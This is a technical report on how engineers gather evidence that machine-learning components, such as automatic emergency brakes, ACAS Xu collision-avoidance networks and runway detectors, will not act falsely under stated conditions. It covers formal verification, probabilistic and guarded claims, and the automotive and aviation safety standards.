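# Evidence that a machine-learning component will not act under a specified condition

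## What it means to claim that a component will not act

An automatic emergency braking system detects an imminent collision and applies the car's brakes if the driver does not. In many such systems, a neural network does part of the detecting by using camera or radar data to locate the vehicles and pedestrians ahead. This network is a learned component, meaning a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules written by a programmer. Most requirements on an emergency brake concern what it must do, but a few concern what it must not do. For example, road crews cover open trenches with steel plates that are safe to drive over, but radar can still detect a plate as a large metal object. A car that brakes hard for one surprises the driver behind it. The US rule, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, therefore limits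 false activation, meaning an action taken when the condition for it is absent. As the car approaches a steel plate at 80 km/h, the system must not add 0.25 g or more to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce.

A claim of non-action, such as "the brake will not fire at a steel plate", is a claim that a component will not produce a given output or action while a stated condition holds. Engineers in the automotive and aviation industries need evidence for many such claims. They collect it from track tests, statistics, mathematical proofs and vehicles already in use. Which of these can support a claim depends on its exact wording.

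Along with the brake, this report uses two recurring examples from aviation. The first is collision avoidance, where a system advises a pilot or an autopilot how to turn when another aircraft comes near. The usual test case is a set of small neural networks for a system called ACAS Xu. The second is runway detection, which means finding the runway in a camera image during landing so that the aircraft can work out its position from it.

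### The form of the claim

The claim that a component will not act under a condition C means that, for inputs x arising under C, the component's output f(x) is not in the set A of forbidden outputs.

Even defining A takes some thought. Under the eCFR standard, a car that adds 0.2 g of braking at the plate passes, and so does a car that sounds a collision warning, because the limit covers only braking. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares the box that a network draws around a runway with the true box, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. It counts a detection as false if this ratio is below 0.7, while most applications use 0.5. A box with a ratio of 0.6 is therefore a false detection in this paper but would be correct at the usual threshold.

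The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network takes five measurements of an encounter (distance, angles and speeds) and returns one of five advisories: strong left, weak left, strong right, weak right, or "clear of conflict". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a property that the system's engineers wrote down, which is that the network must not output "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. "Acting" here therefore covers any output, including one that leads the pilot to do nothing.

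The claim comes in three strengths. A universal claim allows no exceptions:

$$\forall x:\; x \in C \Rightarrow f(x) \notin A$$

One counterexample refutes the claim that a component will not act under condition C. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) frames the same problem as a search for an input that satisfies the input condition and gives an unsafe output. Testing can prove the claim only if C contains few enough inputs to try them all. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out that a test checks a single input vector, while a proof covers every input in a region.

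A probabilistic claim tolerates exceptions up to a stated rate p:

$$P(f(x) \in A \mid C) \le p$$

It is not obvious where the probability comes from. A network that has stopped learning is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output, right or wrong. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, locates the randomness in the world. Inputs occur with certain frequencies, and the failure probability of the model is the total frequency of the inputs that it gets wrong. Restricted to C, this becomes

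$$P(A \mid C) = \sum_{x \in C} \mathbf{1}[f(x) \in A]\; P(x \mid C)$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the output is forbidden and 0 otherwise. The number p therefore describes a component together with a pattern of use. If a manufacturer sells the same car in a city where the plates are shinier or the sun stands lower, p can change although the network has not.

A guarded claim allows for errors by the component and relies on a separate guard to detect C and block A. Suppose the component produces a forbidden output with probability p under C, and the guard lets a fraction r of those outputs through. The system then acts wrongly with probability p × r. The value of r must be estimated from cases in which the component has already failed. If the network and the guard both depend on one camera, and glare disrupts both, r may be close to 1 in the cases where the guard is needed, even if the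 guard performs well on average. Guards also cause some loss of service, which Dario and colleagues measure as the share of safe situations that a monitor (a guard that watches the component in operation) wrongly rejects.

### The component's output and the vehicle's action

The federal limit applies to the deceleration of a car, while a claim about a neural network applies to numbers inside a computer. Several steps lie between those numbers and the deceleration, and errors can disappear or arise at each one.

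Pai describes an aircraft system that warns the crew when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The model is a neural network that looks at one image at a time. The component consists of the model, its pre-processing and its post-processing, which confirms a sign only if at least 6 images in a window of 12 contain a detection. The system adds a controller, which sends the alert. A single false detection by the model cannot cause an alert by itself, and a fault in the controller's logic can cause one even when the model has made no mistake. Evidence that the model seldom gives a false detection therefore helps support the claim that the crew will seldom get a false alert, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for that claim.

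To carry a result from the network up to the system, Cordeiro and colleagues set out a chain of three proofs:

1. The network satisfies some property of its input and output numbers.
2. Any network with that property, once wrapped in its input and output processing, satisfies a property of real objects.
3. Any program that contains such a wrapped network satisfies the property that the user wanted in the first place.

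Researchers have worked mostly on the first link. The second is awkward because the network's numbers do not match one to one with the objects they represent, which Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. Their example is a yes-or-no input encoded as 0.0 or 1.0. Verification tools usually let it take any value between 0 and 1 because this reduces the computation. The proof then also has to hold for 0.97, which corresponds to nothing in the world, and a counterexample at 0.97 gives the engineer no information about the real system.

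### How to write down the condition

The condition C can be a statement about the world, about measurements or about raw sensor data. "A steel plate lies on the road" is a statement about the world. The eCFR standard makes it fairly precise by specifying a plate measuring 2.4 m by 3.7 m by 25 mm, a dry road, and daytime with no fog, smoke or rain. Anyone with a test track can set this up and drive a car at the plate, which tests the whole chain from sensor to brake. But nobody can test every plate in every light. Nor can anyone prove mathematically how the network will respond to a steel plate, because its input is an array of numbers and the standard gives no formula relating the plate to those numbers.

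The condition in the ACAS Xu property is defined by measured variables. "Directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft" becomes an interval for each of the five measurements, and together these intervals form a box in five-dimensional space. A verification program can examine the whole box, but the box contains sensor readings, which may be wrong. If an intruder is head-on but a faulty sensor places it well off to the side, the input falls outside the box and the proof does not cover the encounter. Engineers therefore need separate evidence that the measurements are accurate enough.

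For a camera the input is pixels, and here the condition is hardest to write. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) offers a specification in ordinary language: the controller always predicts a right turn "if the input image indicates a *RIGHT* turn". To use it, a verifier needs a polytope, which is a region with flat sides, in the space of the network's inputs. Which images "indicate" a right turn is the very thing that the developers trained a network to recognise, because they could not write it down. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the common way out. Developers take the images they have, draw a small region around each, and let the union of the regions stand in for the condition. The property to prove is usually robustness, which means that for a known image x̂ and small constants ε and δ,

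$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(\hat{x}) - f(x)\| \le \delta$$

If the network correctly ignores a steel plate in one photograph, a proof can extend that result to every image that differs from the photograph only by tiny changes in the pixels. A photograph of the same plate taken from two metres further left will normally differ by more than that, so the proof does not cover it. The proof is valid, but it does not show that the network will ignore steel plates in general.

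Conditions stated in physical terms are the ones people care about, and they allow tests and statistics. Conditions stated in measured variables also allow proof, but require an assumption about the sensors. Conditions stated in pixels still allow proof, but it may be about something other than the condition of interest.

### Inside and outside the design domain

A learned component's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its developers built it for, which may include weather, geography, time of day and speed. In aviation, the second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) *Concept Paper* (2024) uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system and "operational design domain" for the more detailed conditions of the learned part. The ODD needs this detail because developers use it to choose training data and to set up monitoring in operation.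 *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a tabular language for both domains because, according to its abstract, no further guidance on these concepts exists.

The runway detector of Dario and colleagues has an ODD with four conditions: the runway has distinctive markings, the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, the runway is fully visible, and the weather is clear and it is daytime. The cone is a set of ranges for six quantities, such as distance (0.08 to 3 nautical miles) and roll (10 degrees either way). When the researchers compared an existing set of 12,212 training images with the cone, only about 64 per cent fell inside it. They could not check the weather because the data set does not record it, so no monitor based on the recorded variables could have enforced that condition.

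The condition in a claim of non-action can lie inside or outside the component's operational design domain (ODD). A steel plate on a dry road in daylight is an ordinary thing for a car to meet, so it lies inside the ODD of any sensible emergency brake. Developers can include plates in the training and test data, and the error rate on those data bears directly on the claim that the brake will not act on a plate. Fog is outside the ODD that Dario and colleagues use for runway detection, so their training data need not contain any. A low error rate in clear weather then hardly supports a claim that the detector will not report a runway in the wrong place in fog. The developer must either make a guarded claim, in which something detects the fog and switches the detector off, or run special tests in conditions that the detector was never meant to handle. A proposal for guidance on the draft UN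 rules for automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs has published, allows confirmatory tests inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it.

Some conditions of use also fall outside the test conditions of a standard. The US limit on false braking, for example, applies under test conditions that exclude rain. The test therefore doesn't cover a wet plate, even though people drive in the rain and expect the brake to work there.

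### Why the two error rates belong together

A claim about false activation means little without a claim about missed activation, which is a failure to act when action was required. A disconnected brake satisfies the universal claim that it never activates for a steel plate, but it is useless. Similarly, a collision-avoidance network that never outputs "clear of conflict" meets the requirement not to give that output for head-on intruders, but it also orders turns when no other aircraft is near. The eCFR standard covers both kinds of failure. A car must not brake hard for the plate, and in other tests it must avoid hitting a stopped or slower vehicle and a pedestrian dummy.

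In most detectors, one threshold controls both false activations and missed activations. The network gives each detection a confidence score, and the software discards detections that score below the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false activations but increases missed ones. Dario and colleagues set theirs at 0.695, the value that gives the best F1 score, a standard measure that combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real objects found. That is a reasonable default for an experiment but a poor way to settle a safety question, because the F1 score does not account for which error does more harm.

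Pai's sign detector shows how steep the exchange can be. He requires the network to miss a sign in at most 10 per cent of the images that contain one. If errors in different images are independent, and if the software confirms a sign when at least k of n images contain a detection, the probability of missing a real sign is

$$P(\text{miss}) = \sum_{i=n-k+1}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p_{\text{miss}}^{\,i}\,(1-p_{\text{miss}})^{n-i}$$

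Pai calculates only the misses and assumes that no other object in view resembles the sign. Suppose the network also makes false detections, reporting a sign in 10 per cent of the images that contain none, again independently. With a window of 12 images, the two errors are as follows:

| Detections needed, out of 12 | Chance of missing a real sign | Chance of a false alert |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000000005 | 0.11 |
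| 6 (Pai's choice) | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |
| 9 | 0.026 | 0.0000002 |

A developer who quoted only the false-alert figure for nine detections would make the component seem excellent, even though it would miss one sign in forty. Changing the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other. To lower both, the developer needs a better network or more images, and more images take time to collect while the aircraft is moving. Pai's window of 12 follows from the taxiing speed, the pilot's reaction time and the braking distance.

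The very small numbers in the table assume that the network's errors are independent, which is a strong assumption for images taken a fraction of a second apart. At the other extreme, if the network got all 12 images right or all 12 wrong, the chance of missing a sign would be 0.1 at every threshold. When six detections are needed, that is about 2,000 times the figure in the table.

### From a rate to a fleet

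To estimate how often something will go wrong, the error rate per encounter must be multiplied by the number of encounters. Suppose a car meets condition C (a plate, a manhole cover, a low sign over the road) 20 times in every 1,000 km, and that P(A | C) is 0.001. A car that covers 15,000 km a year meets the condition 300 times and acts wrongly 0.3 times a year, or about once in three years. Many owners would never notice a problem. A million such cars meet the condition 300 million times a year and act wrongly 300,000 times. To limit the fleet to 30 false activations a year, the manufacturer would need a rate of one in ten million encounters.

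The harmless condition is also much more common than the dangerous one. If the same car needs its emergency brake once in ten years, it will brake wrongly three times for every time it brakes correctly, even though it does not brake in 99.9 per cent of harmless encounters.

Aviation engineers do this calculation in reverse. They start with a quantitative safety objective, which is an upper limit on the average probability of a hazardous event per flight or per hour, and divide it by exposure. In Pai's example, the safety assessment allows the sign detector 4 failures in 10,000 flights. An aircraft meets an average of two such signs per flight, so he halves the limit to 2 failures in 10,000 signs.

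A fleet average also hides how errors are distributed. Because the network is deterministic, its errors are unlikely to be spread evenly over 300 million encounters. They will tend to recur at particular places and times, such as at a plate on a bend when the sun is behind it. Most drivers will then have no false activations, while a few commuters will have one every week.

### Verification, validation and the assurance case

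Verification means checking that a component meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements are the right ones, so that a system that meets them does what people need in actual use. Driving at the standard plate and measuring the deceleration is verification, while finding out whether a flush, flat, 25 mm plate resembles the plates on real roads is part of validation. A component can pass verification and fail validation. In a 2026 paper on its approach to artificial intelligence, EASA counts verification, validation, robustness tests and performance monitoring among the evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain.

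An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the first global rules for driverless vehicles, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, rest on this approach. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a draft of the rules in which a manufacturer uses the safety case to show that it has defined its safety objectives, dealt with the hazards and validated the system for its intended scope. For the steel plate, a safety case would have to state which plates and weather it covers, how much braking counts as a false activation, and what rate per encounter is tolerable. It would also have to show that the same software, at the same threshold,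 still stops for a pedestrian.

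## Process evidence under the road-vehicle standards

Much of the evidence in a car maker's safety case is process evidence, which records how engineers built a component. It consists of hazard analyses, requirements, data records, reviews and test reports. Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out most of what a developer should produce. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, ISO 21448 covers systems that behave dangerously without any fault, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers components that use artificial intelligence. The requirement that a car must not brake without cause falls under all three and takes a different form in each.

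### Unintended braking as a fault

Under ISO 26262, engineers begin with a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways a function could go wrong, such as braking for no reason, and the driving situations in which this could happen. As *Risk Management Core* (2023) describes, they then estimate each combination's severity (how badly it could injure people), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily the people involved could avoid the harm). Tables in the standard convert these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, the most demanding, and determines how much rigour the development needs. A hazard that falls below A needs only ordinary quality management (QM).

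For each hazardous event, the engineers also write a safety goal. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) gives the example that the system must not cause unintended deceleration by cutting power to the wheels. This goal is rated ASIL C, and its safe state is a disengaged cruise control. A goal that covers several driving situations takes the highest level found among them. The paper avoids dividing the situations too finely. Following a lorry is common, for example, but following one downhill on a wet motorway at night is rare. If a developer split the common situation into many rare ones, each could get a low exposure rating, and the same system could end up with a lower ASIL.

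Unintended braking has no fixed level. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the usual goal as avoiding "unnecessary braking above comfort level" in a given scenario, with an integrity level anywhere from QM to ASIL D. The harm depends on how hard the car brakes and for how long. Suppose the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react:

| Deceleration of the car in front | Duration | Gap lost before the driver behind reacts |
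|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s² (near full braking) | 1 s | 9 m |
| 9 m/s² | 0.3 s | 3.6 m |
| 2.5 m/s² (about 0.25 g) | 1 s | 2.5 m |

A developer can make a false activation much less dangerous by capping the deceleration or its duration. The cap can be a few lines of conventional code, which ISO 26262 suits well, and it works whatever the network outputs. But the car will also brake less for a real pedestrian, unless another check can lift the cap in time.

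The network itself fits ISO 26262 less well, because the standard targets hazards that arise from malfunctioning behaviour (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*). If a memory error changes one of the network's weights and triggers the brake, that is a malfunction, and engineers can guard against it with error-correcting memory. But the network can also mistake a steel plate for a car when every weight has the value that training gave it, the processor does every multiplication correctly, and the code contains no programming mistakes. The conference slides *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025) reduce ISO 26262 to whether engineers have correctly implemented the specified functionality. Nobody has fully specified the functionality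 of a network that recognises vehicles, so a correct implementation gives little assurance about the plate.

### Unintended braking without a fault

ISO 21448 covers this gap under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Under the standard, the steel plate is a triggering condition, an external circumstance that sets off hazardous behaviour in a system with no fault. The weakness it exposes, such as a radar that measures height poorly or a training set with too few plates, is a functional insufficiency.

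ISO (2022) divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. A plate that causes a prototype to brake is a known hazardous scenario. The developers can improve the system or restrict its use and then test it again. If the prototype no longer brakes, the plate becomes a known harmless scenario. An unusual bridge joint that has the same effect, but that the developers have not thought of, is an unknown hazardous scenario. Developers look for these by exploring real roads and running long fleet tests. Searching cannot show that none are left, so the standard also requires a limit on the remaining risk.

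The standard uses emergency braking as an example, and Betschinske and colleagues set out the steps. Developers first identify unintended braking as hazardous behaviour, because another car may hit the braking vehicle from behind or its occupants may fall. Drivers cannot generally control these events, which are not generally harmless, so the analysis continues. It must also consider hazards outside the system's operational design domain.

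Next comes the acceptance criterion, which is the threshold that the remaining risk must meet. The standard lists several ways to justify one. For example, the developers may show that the system is at least as safe as an existing one, or that it prevents more harm than it causes. In the braking example, unintended braking must be no more likely than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. To put a number on this, the developers divide the total distance that all vehicles drive in a year, M, by the number of rear-end collisions, A:

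$$B = \frac{M}{A}$$

Suppose drivers in a country cover 600 billion km a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions. Then B is 2 million km, and the emergency brake may fire wrongly at most once in that distance. The standard recommends a high estimate of M and a low estimate of A, which makes the criterion stricter. Betschinske and colleagues point out that most false activations will not cause a collision, which makes the comparison cautious, but also that an emergency brake cannot prevent every rear-end collision, which makes it more lenient.

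The developers then need a validation target, meaning a test result that would show that the system meets the criterion. If they test by driving on public roads and allow no false activations, the distance they need is

$$\tau = -\frac{\ln(\alpha)}{A_H}$$

Here A_H is the tolerable rate of false activations, and α is the highest acceptable chance of passing a system that exceeds it. With α at 5 per cent and A_H at one per 2 million km, the target is about 6 million km without a false activation. A single false activation fails the test, and the developers cannot reverse that by driving further.

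They can reduce the distance by arguing that few false activations cause harm. Suppose another car is close behind in one of every five false activations, and its driver fails to avoid a collision in one of every four of those cases. Then one false activation in twenty leads to a collision, so the tolerable rate of false activations rises to one in 100,000 km and the test drive shrinks to about 300,000 km. The network is unchanged and the reduction depends on the two fractions, so a reviewer needs to know where they came from and whether they hold for this car on its intended roads.

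An annex to ISO 21448 also splits the rate of hazardous behaviour into two factors:

$$E[\text{hazardous behaviour}] = P(\text{hazardous behaviour} \mid \text{trigger}) \times E[\text{trigger}]$$

E[trigger] is how often the triggering condition arises. The other factor is the same quantity as P(A | C) in a probabilistic claim of non-action, so a developer can use the standard to derive a limit for the steel plate from a limit for the whole car. A test on public roads measures this factor only if the car meets plates, and a car could cover 6 million km of motorway without meeting one. Betschinske and colleagues stress that a validation target counts only if the test covers the relevant scenarios well enough, so developers must also justify their choice of routes.

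### Requirements on a trained component

ISO 21448 gives little guidance on how to build the network. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024 to add this guidance. A PAS, or publicly available specification, can be issued more quickly than a full standard, and ISO already lists this one for revision. It covers the risk from "output insufficiencies" in AI elements, along with systematic errors and random hardware errors. A network produces an insufficient output if, for example, it reports a vehicle where there is only a steel plate, even though nothing in the car is faulty.

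The document describes a lifecycle in which engineers derive safety requirements for the AI system, choose a design, specify and build the datasets, train the model, test it and analyse its weaknesses. They then monitor it in use, and a finding at any step can send them back to an earlier one. The datasets have their own lifecycle, with requirements, design, verification and maintenance. The document does not cover hazard analysis, because engineers have already done it for the whole vehicle under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

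ISO/PAS 8800 gives principles for "a project-specific assurance argument", so each developer has to argue why its own evidence is enough for its own component. The document sets no minimum number of training images and no maximum rate of false detections. ISO explains that AI has too many applications, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. This avoids arbitrary numbers, but two developers can follow the document and produce very different amounts of evidence, and a reviewer has to judge each argument on its merits.

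*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, the British national standards body, shows what such an argument contains. It follows a camera-based stop-sign detector through the lifecycle. A false detection creates the same hazard as braking for the steel plate.

| Step | Evidence that the developers produce |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Detect a stop sign in 95% of frames when it is within 80 m; limit false detections; place the sign within 1.2 m of its true position |
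| Requirements on the network | A mean average precision of at least 0.90, over stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obscured signs and damaged signs |
| Data | About 52,000 images from German roads, in 43 classes of sign; a check for signs not found in the UK; spot checks of labels; synthetic images where real ones are too few |
| Training | A log of design decisions, such as starting from a network built for an autonomous truck, and the reasons for choosing one model among many |
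| Verification | A test set built by people outside the development team, and scores under increasing artificial haze |

The claim of non-action in this example is the limit on false detections, which requires that where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This probably means that the network must report no stop sign in at least 99 per cent of such frames, although read literally it would allow a false detection in 99 per cent of them. Even under the stricter reading, the network could report an absent sign 18 times a minute if the camera records 30 frames a second. The car is safe only if later software waits for several detections before it acts, as in Pai's sign detector, and if the errors do not come in long runs.

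Hawkins then combines all three safety requirements into mean average precision, which makes the limit on false detections harder to trace. This score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well it places them. He notes that the developers must justify the claim that a score of 0.90 satisfies all three requirements, which is difficult for false detections. Suppose a test set has 1,000 frames with a stop sign and 1,000 without, and the network finds 950 of the signs but also reports a sign in 50 of the empty frames. It has found 95 per cent of the signs, and 95 per cent of its detections are correct. If it places its boxes well, the usual calculation gives an average precision of at least 0.95 × 0.95, or just over 0.90, so the network passes. Yet it has reported a sign in 5 per cent of the empty frames, five times the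 limit. On a road where one frame in a thousand contains a stop sign, about 98 per cent of its detections would be false. Hawkins reports the chosen model's average precision but not a separate rate of false detections.

The data requirements have a similar gap. Hawkins names trees and advertising boards as objects that the network might mistake for a stop sign, but none of his five example requirements calls for pictures of them. Four concern the signs: which signs appear, how staff draw the boxes around them, how many examples each class has, and which combinations of weather, light and damage are covered. The fifth, that the images should be representative of what the car's camera records, could apply to frames without a sign. But the developers check it by comparing the resolution and performance of two cameras, which doesn't show what is in the pictures.

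The work on fog is more useful. The chosen model scores above 0.90 until the artificial haze level reaches 0.5, and beyond that it fails. The developers report this limit to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who can add another sensor or restrict driving in thick fog. Hawkins does not convert the haze level into a visibility distance, which those engineers would need to write the restriction.

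### Standards and rules for driverless vehicles

Several further documents apply to self-driving cars, where more actions depend on learned components. UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires a safety case. *Risk Management Core* notes that UL 4600 covers risk assessment explicitly, whereas ISO 21448 mostly refers to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk. ISO/TS 5083 covers automated driving systems, and one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them.

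A draft of ISO/TS 5083, quoted by Betschinske and colleagues, suggests about as much road testing for level 3 systems, which drive themselves in certain conditions and hand control back to a person when necessary, as for current level 2 systems, which a driver supervises throughout. For higher levels of automation, the test distance would be too long to drive if developers calculated it as ISO 21448 does for the emergency brake. A developer who follows the draft will therefore need other evidence that the system meets its acceptance criterion.

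The UN rules on automated driving also rely heavily on process evidence. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted them on 24 June 2026 as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which cover two groups of countries. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their simulations and other test environments are credible, record safety data in the vehicle and monitor its performance after sale. The driving system must also perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Cars with automatic emergency braking but no automated driving come under separate rules, which include track tests.

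Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the secretary of the working group that drafted the rules also expects January. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to the agreement behind Regulation No. 185. Countries that use the other version must implement it through their own national rules.

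Governments are already discussing changes. A United Kingdom paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Where the assessment provision is missing, an approval authority must enforce a requirement that it has no agreed way to check. Japan has raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which one model does everything from perception to decision. Hawkins could write a limit on false stop signs because his detector produces a list of signs. An end-to-end model may produce no such list, in which case the developer can state the requirement only in terms of what the car does. The Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that manufacturers should run an AI management system covering data, development, testing and changes to the model. The proposal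 would regulate AI through the manufacturer's procedures and set no technical requirements for the model, and manufacturers would not need a new approval for each model update.

### How far process evidence supports the claim

Hawkins's example gives a reason to doubt that a sound procedure reliably produces a network that behaves correctly, which the Dutch proposal needs in order to work well. His developers train many different candidate networks from the same data under the same procedure. Up to that point, the hazard analysis, the requirements and the data records are identical for all of them. If one candidate reports a stop sign when shown a red advertising board and another does not, someone has to test the networks to find out which one makes the mistake, because the records don't distinguish them.

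Process evidence is stronger for conventional software because engineers can trace a requirement further. A reviewer can follow "do not brake without cause" from the safety goal to the design and then to the lines of code that keep the brake off. With a network, the reviewer can trace the requirement only to a dataset and a test score, and no particular weights correspond to it. Joyce and colleagues make the related point that when developers train a model from data without specified requirements, confidence in it depends heavily on whether the testing was adequate.

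The records show whether the developers considered a hazard, which test was meant to address it, and where the component is known to fail. They also let an outsider find omissions. For example, Hawkins's data requirements do not include trees or advertising boards, which a reader could not learn from a score of 0.90.

Defenders of process evidence can also reply that no other evidence can be interpreted without it. A low error rate means little if the developers trained the network on the test images, and only the data records can rule that out. The 6 million km drive has a similar weakness. Suppose a brake that just fails to meet the criterion has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and its developers make a small, useless change after each failure and try again. They will more likely than not pass within 14 attempts. A reviewer can't tell from the successful drive how many failures preceded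 it, and so needs a record of them. A mathematical proof likewise covers only one set of weights, and the manufacturer needs version records to show that the cars it sells contain those weights.

The reply is correct, so good records are necessary for relying on tests and proofs, but they can't replace them. If nobody has tested how an emergency brake responds to a steel plate, even complete records of its development don't show whether a plate will trigger it.

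## Process evidence under the aviation standards

During development, aviation engineers trace every line of conventional software to a written requirement, then run tests to expose any code that no requirement explains. If they find none, they have evidence that the software is unlikely to contain a function nobody asked for. ISO 26262 recommends similar checks for software in cars. Engineers learn very little about a neural network from these checks, and aviation regulators in Europe and the United States have spent several years working out what to use instead.

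### From severity to assurance level

Aircraft developers follow three linked documents. ARP4761A describes methods for assessing safety, ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and DO-178C covers software. Two US standards bodies publish them: SAE International publishes the first two, and RTCA publishes DO-178C. Their European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues equivalent documents under its own numbers.

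The work starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list the ways each function can fail and rate the worst effect of each failure. A runway detector can fail by reporting nothing or by reporting a runway in the wrong place. The crew can abandon the landing and try again if it reports nothing, but the aircraft may crash if the autopilot follows a reported position 50 metres too far left. Claims of non-action mostly concern wrong outputs, which are often the more severe failures. The same network can produce both kinds of failure, so it must meet the assurance level required for the worse one.

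Severity determines both a quantitative safety objective and a development assurance level (DAL). For large airliners, the usual scheme is as follows:

| Worst effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour | DAL | Code coverage under DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | Statements and decisions |
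| Major: much higher workload, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | Statements |
| Minor: slightly higher workload | 10⁻³ | D | None |
| No effect on safety | None | E | DO-178C does not apply |

Engineers apply the numerical limits mainly to hardware, which fails at rates they can measure. Software does not wear out, and any mistake in it was there from the start. DO-178C therefore assigns no failure probability to software. The level instead determines how many objectives the developers must meet, from 26 at level D to 71 at level A.

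The design of a system can lower the assurance level required of a single part. If several independent parts would all have to fail before a catastrophe, ARP4754B allows one to be developed to level A and the others to a level as low as C, or two to be developed to level B. A network at level C could then contribute to a level A function if another part, developed to level A, prevents the catastrophe. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) found relatively little guidance in the aviation literature on how such architectural choices affect the allocation of safety requirements.

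### How DO-178C exposes unexplained code

Under DO-178C, developers refine system requirements into high-level software requirements, and then into low-level ones detailed enough to write code from directly. Reviewers trace from the requirements to the code to find requirements that no code implements, and from the code back to the requirements to find code that implements no requirement. The second check is the one that matters for a claim that a component will not act.

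Engineers then write tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code the tests executed, which is called structural coverage. Suppose a programmer has left in a routine, written for a bench trial, that sounds the cockpit alert whenever a certain memory value equals 7. The routine is not in the requirements, so no test sets the value to 7, and the coverage report shows that the routine's lines never ran. The engineers must find out why. They may have missed a test or a requirement, the code may belong to an option that this aircraft does not use, or the code may be a leftover that they need to delete. They cannot write a test just to run the routine, because every test must come from a requirement.

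The strictest form of structural coverage is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). It requires that every condition in a decision takes both values, that the decision has both outcomes, and that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the controller in the warning system for "No Entry" signs must sound the alert if the aircraft is moving *and* a confirmed sign is ahead, but the programmer has written *or* by mistake.

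| Test | Moving | Sign ahead | Required result | Result with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Alert | Alert |
| 2 | No | No | No alert | No alert |
| 3 | Yes | No | No alert | Alert |
| 4 | No | Yes | No alert | Alert |

Test 1 is enough to run the line that sounds the alert. Tests 1 and 2 together give decision coverage because the decision is true in one and false in the other, but the faulty program passes both. MC/DC requires tests 1, 3 and 4. Tests 1 and 3 differ only in the sign, tests 1 and 4 differ only in the movement, and the required result changes each time. The program fails test 3 because it sounds the alert whenever the aircraft taxis. A decision with ten independent conditions typically needs 11 tests for MC/DC, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

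Full coverage does not prove that the software is correct. A line that divides by the aircraft's speed can run properly in a hundred tests and fail when the speed is zero. Coverage also cannot reveal code that the programmer forgot to write. But the engineers can state the purpose of every line and branch, so a false alert from a forgotten function is unlikely.

### Why the method fails for a neural network

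The code that runs a neural network is short. For each artificial neuron, it multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the results and, in a common design, replaces a negative sum with zero. Engineers can trace this code to requirements and test it like any other code. But whether the network reports a runway depends on the weights, and there may be millions of them. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret the weights, which limits how directly the weights can be linked to the requirements.

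When engineers load numerical data separately from the code, such as a table of engine limits, DO-178C requires them to show that each value is correct. They can look up the right value for an engine limit, but a single model weight has no right value, because another training run could have given it a different one and adjusted the other weights to match.

Structural coverage doesn't help either. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100 per cent coverage. Even the branch that replaces negative sums with zero will normally take both paths during one image, because thousands of neurons use it.

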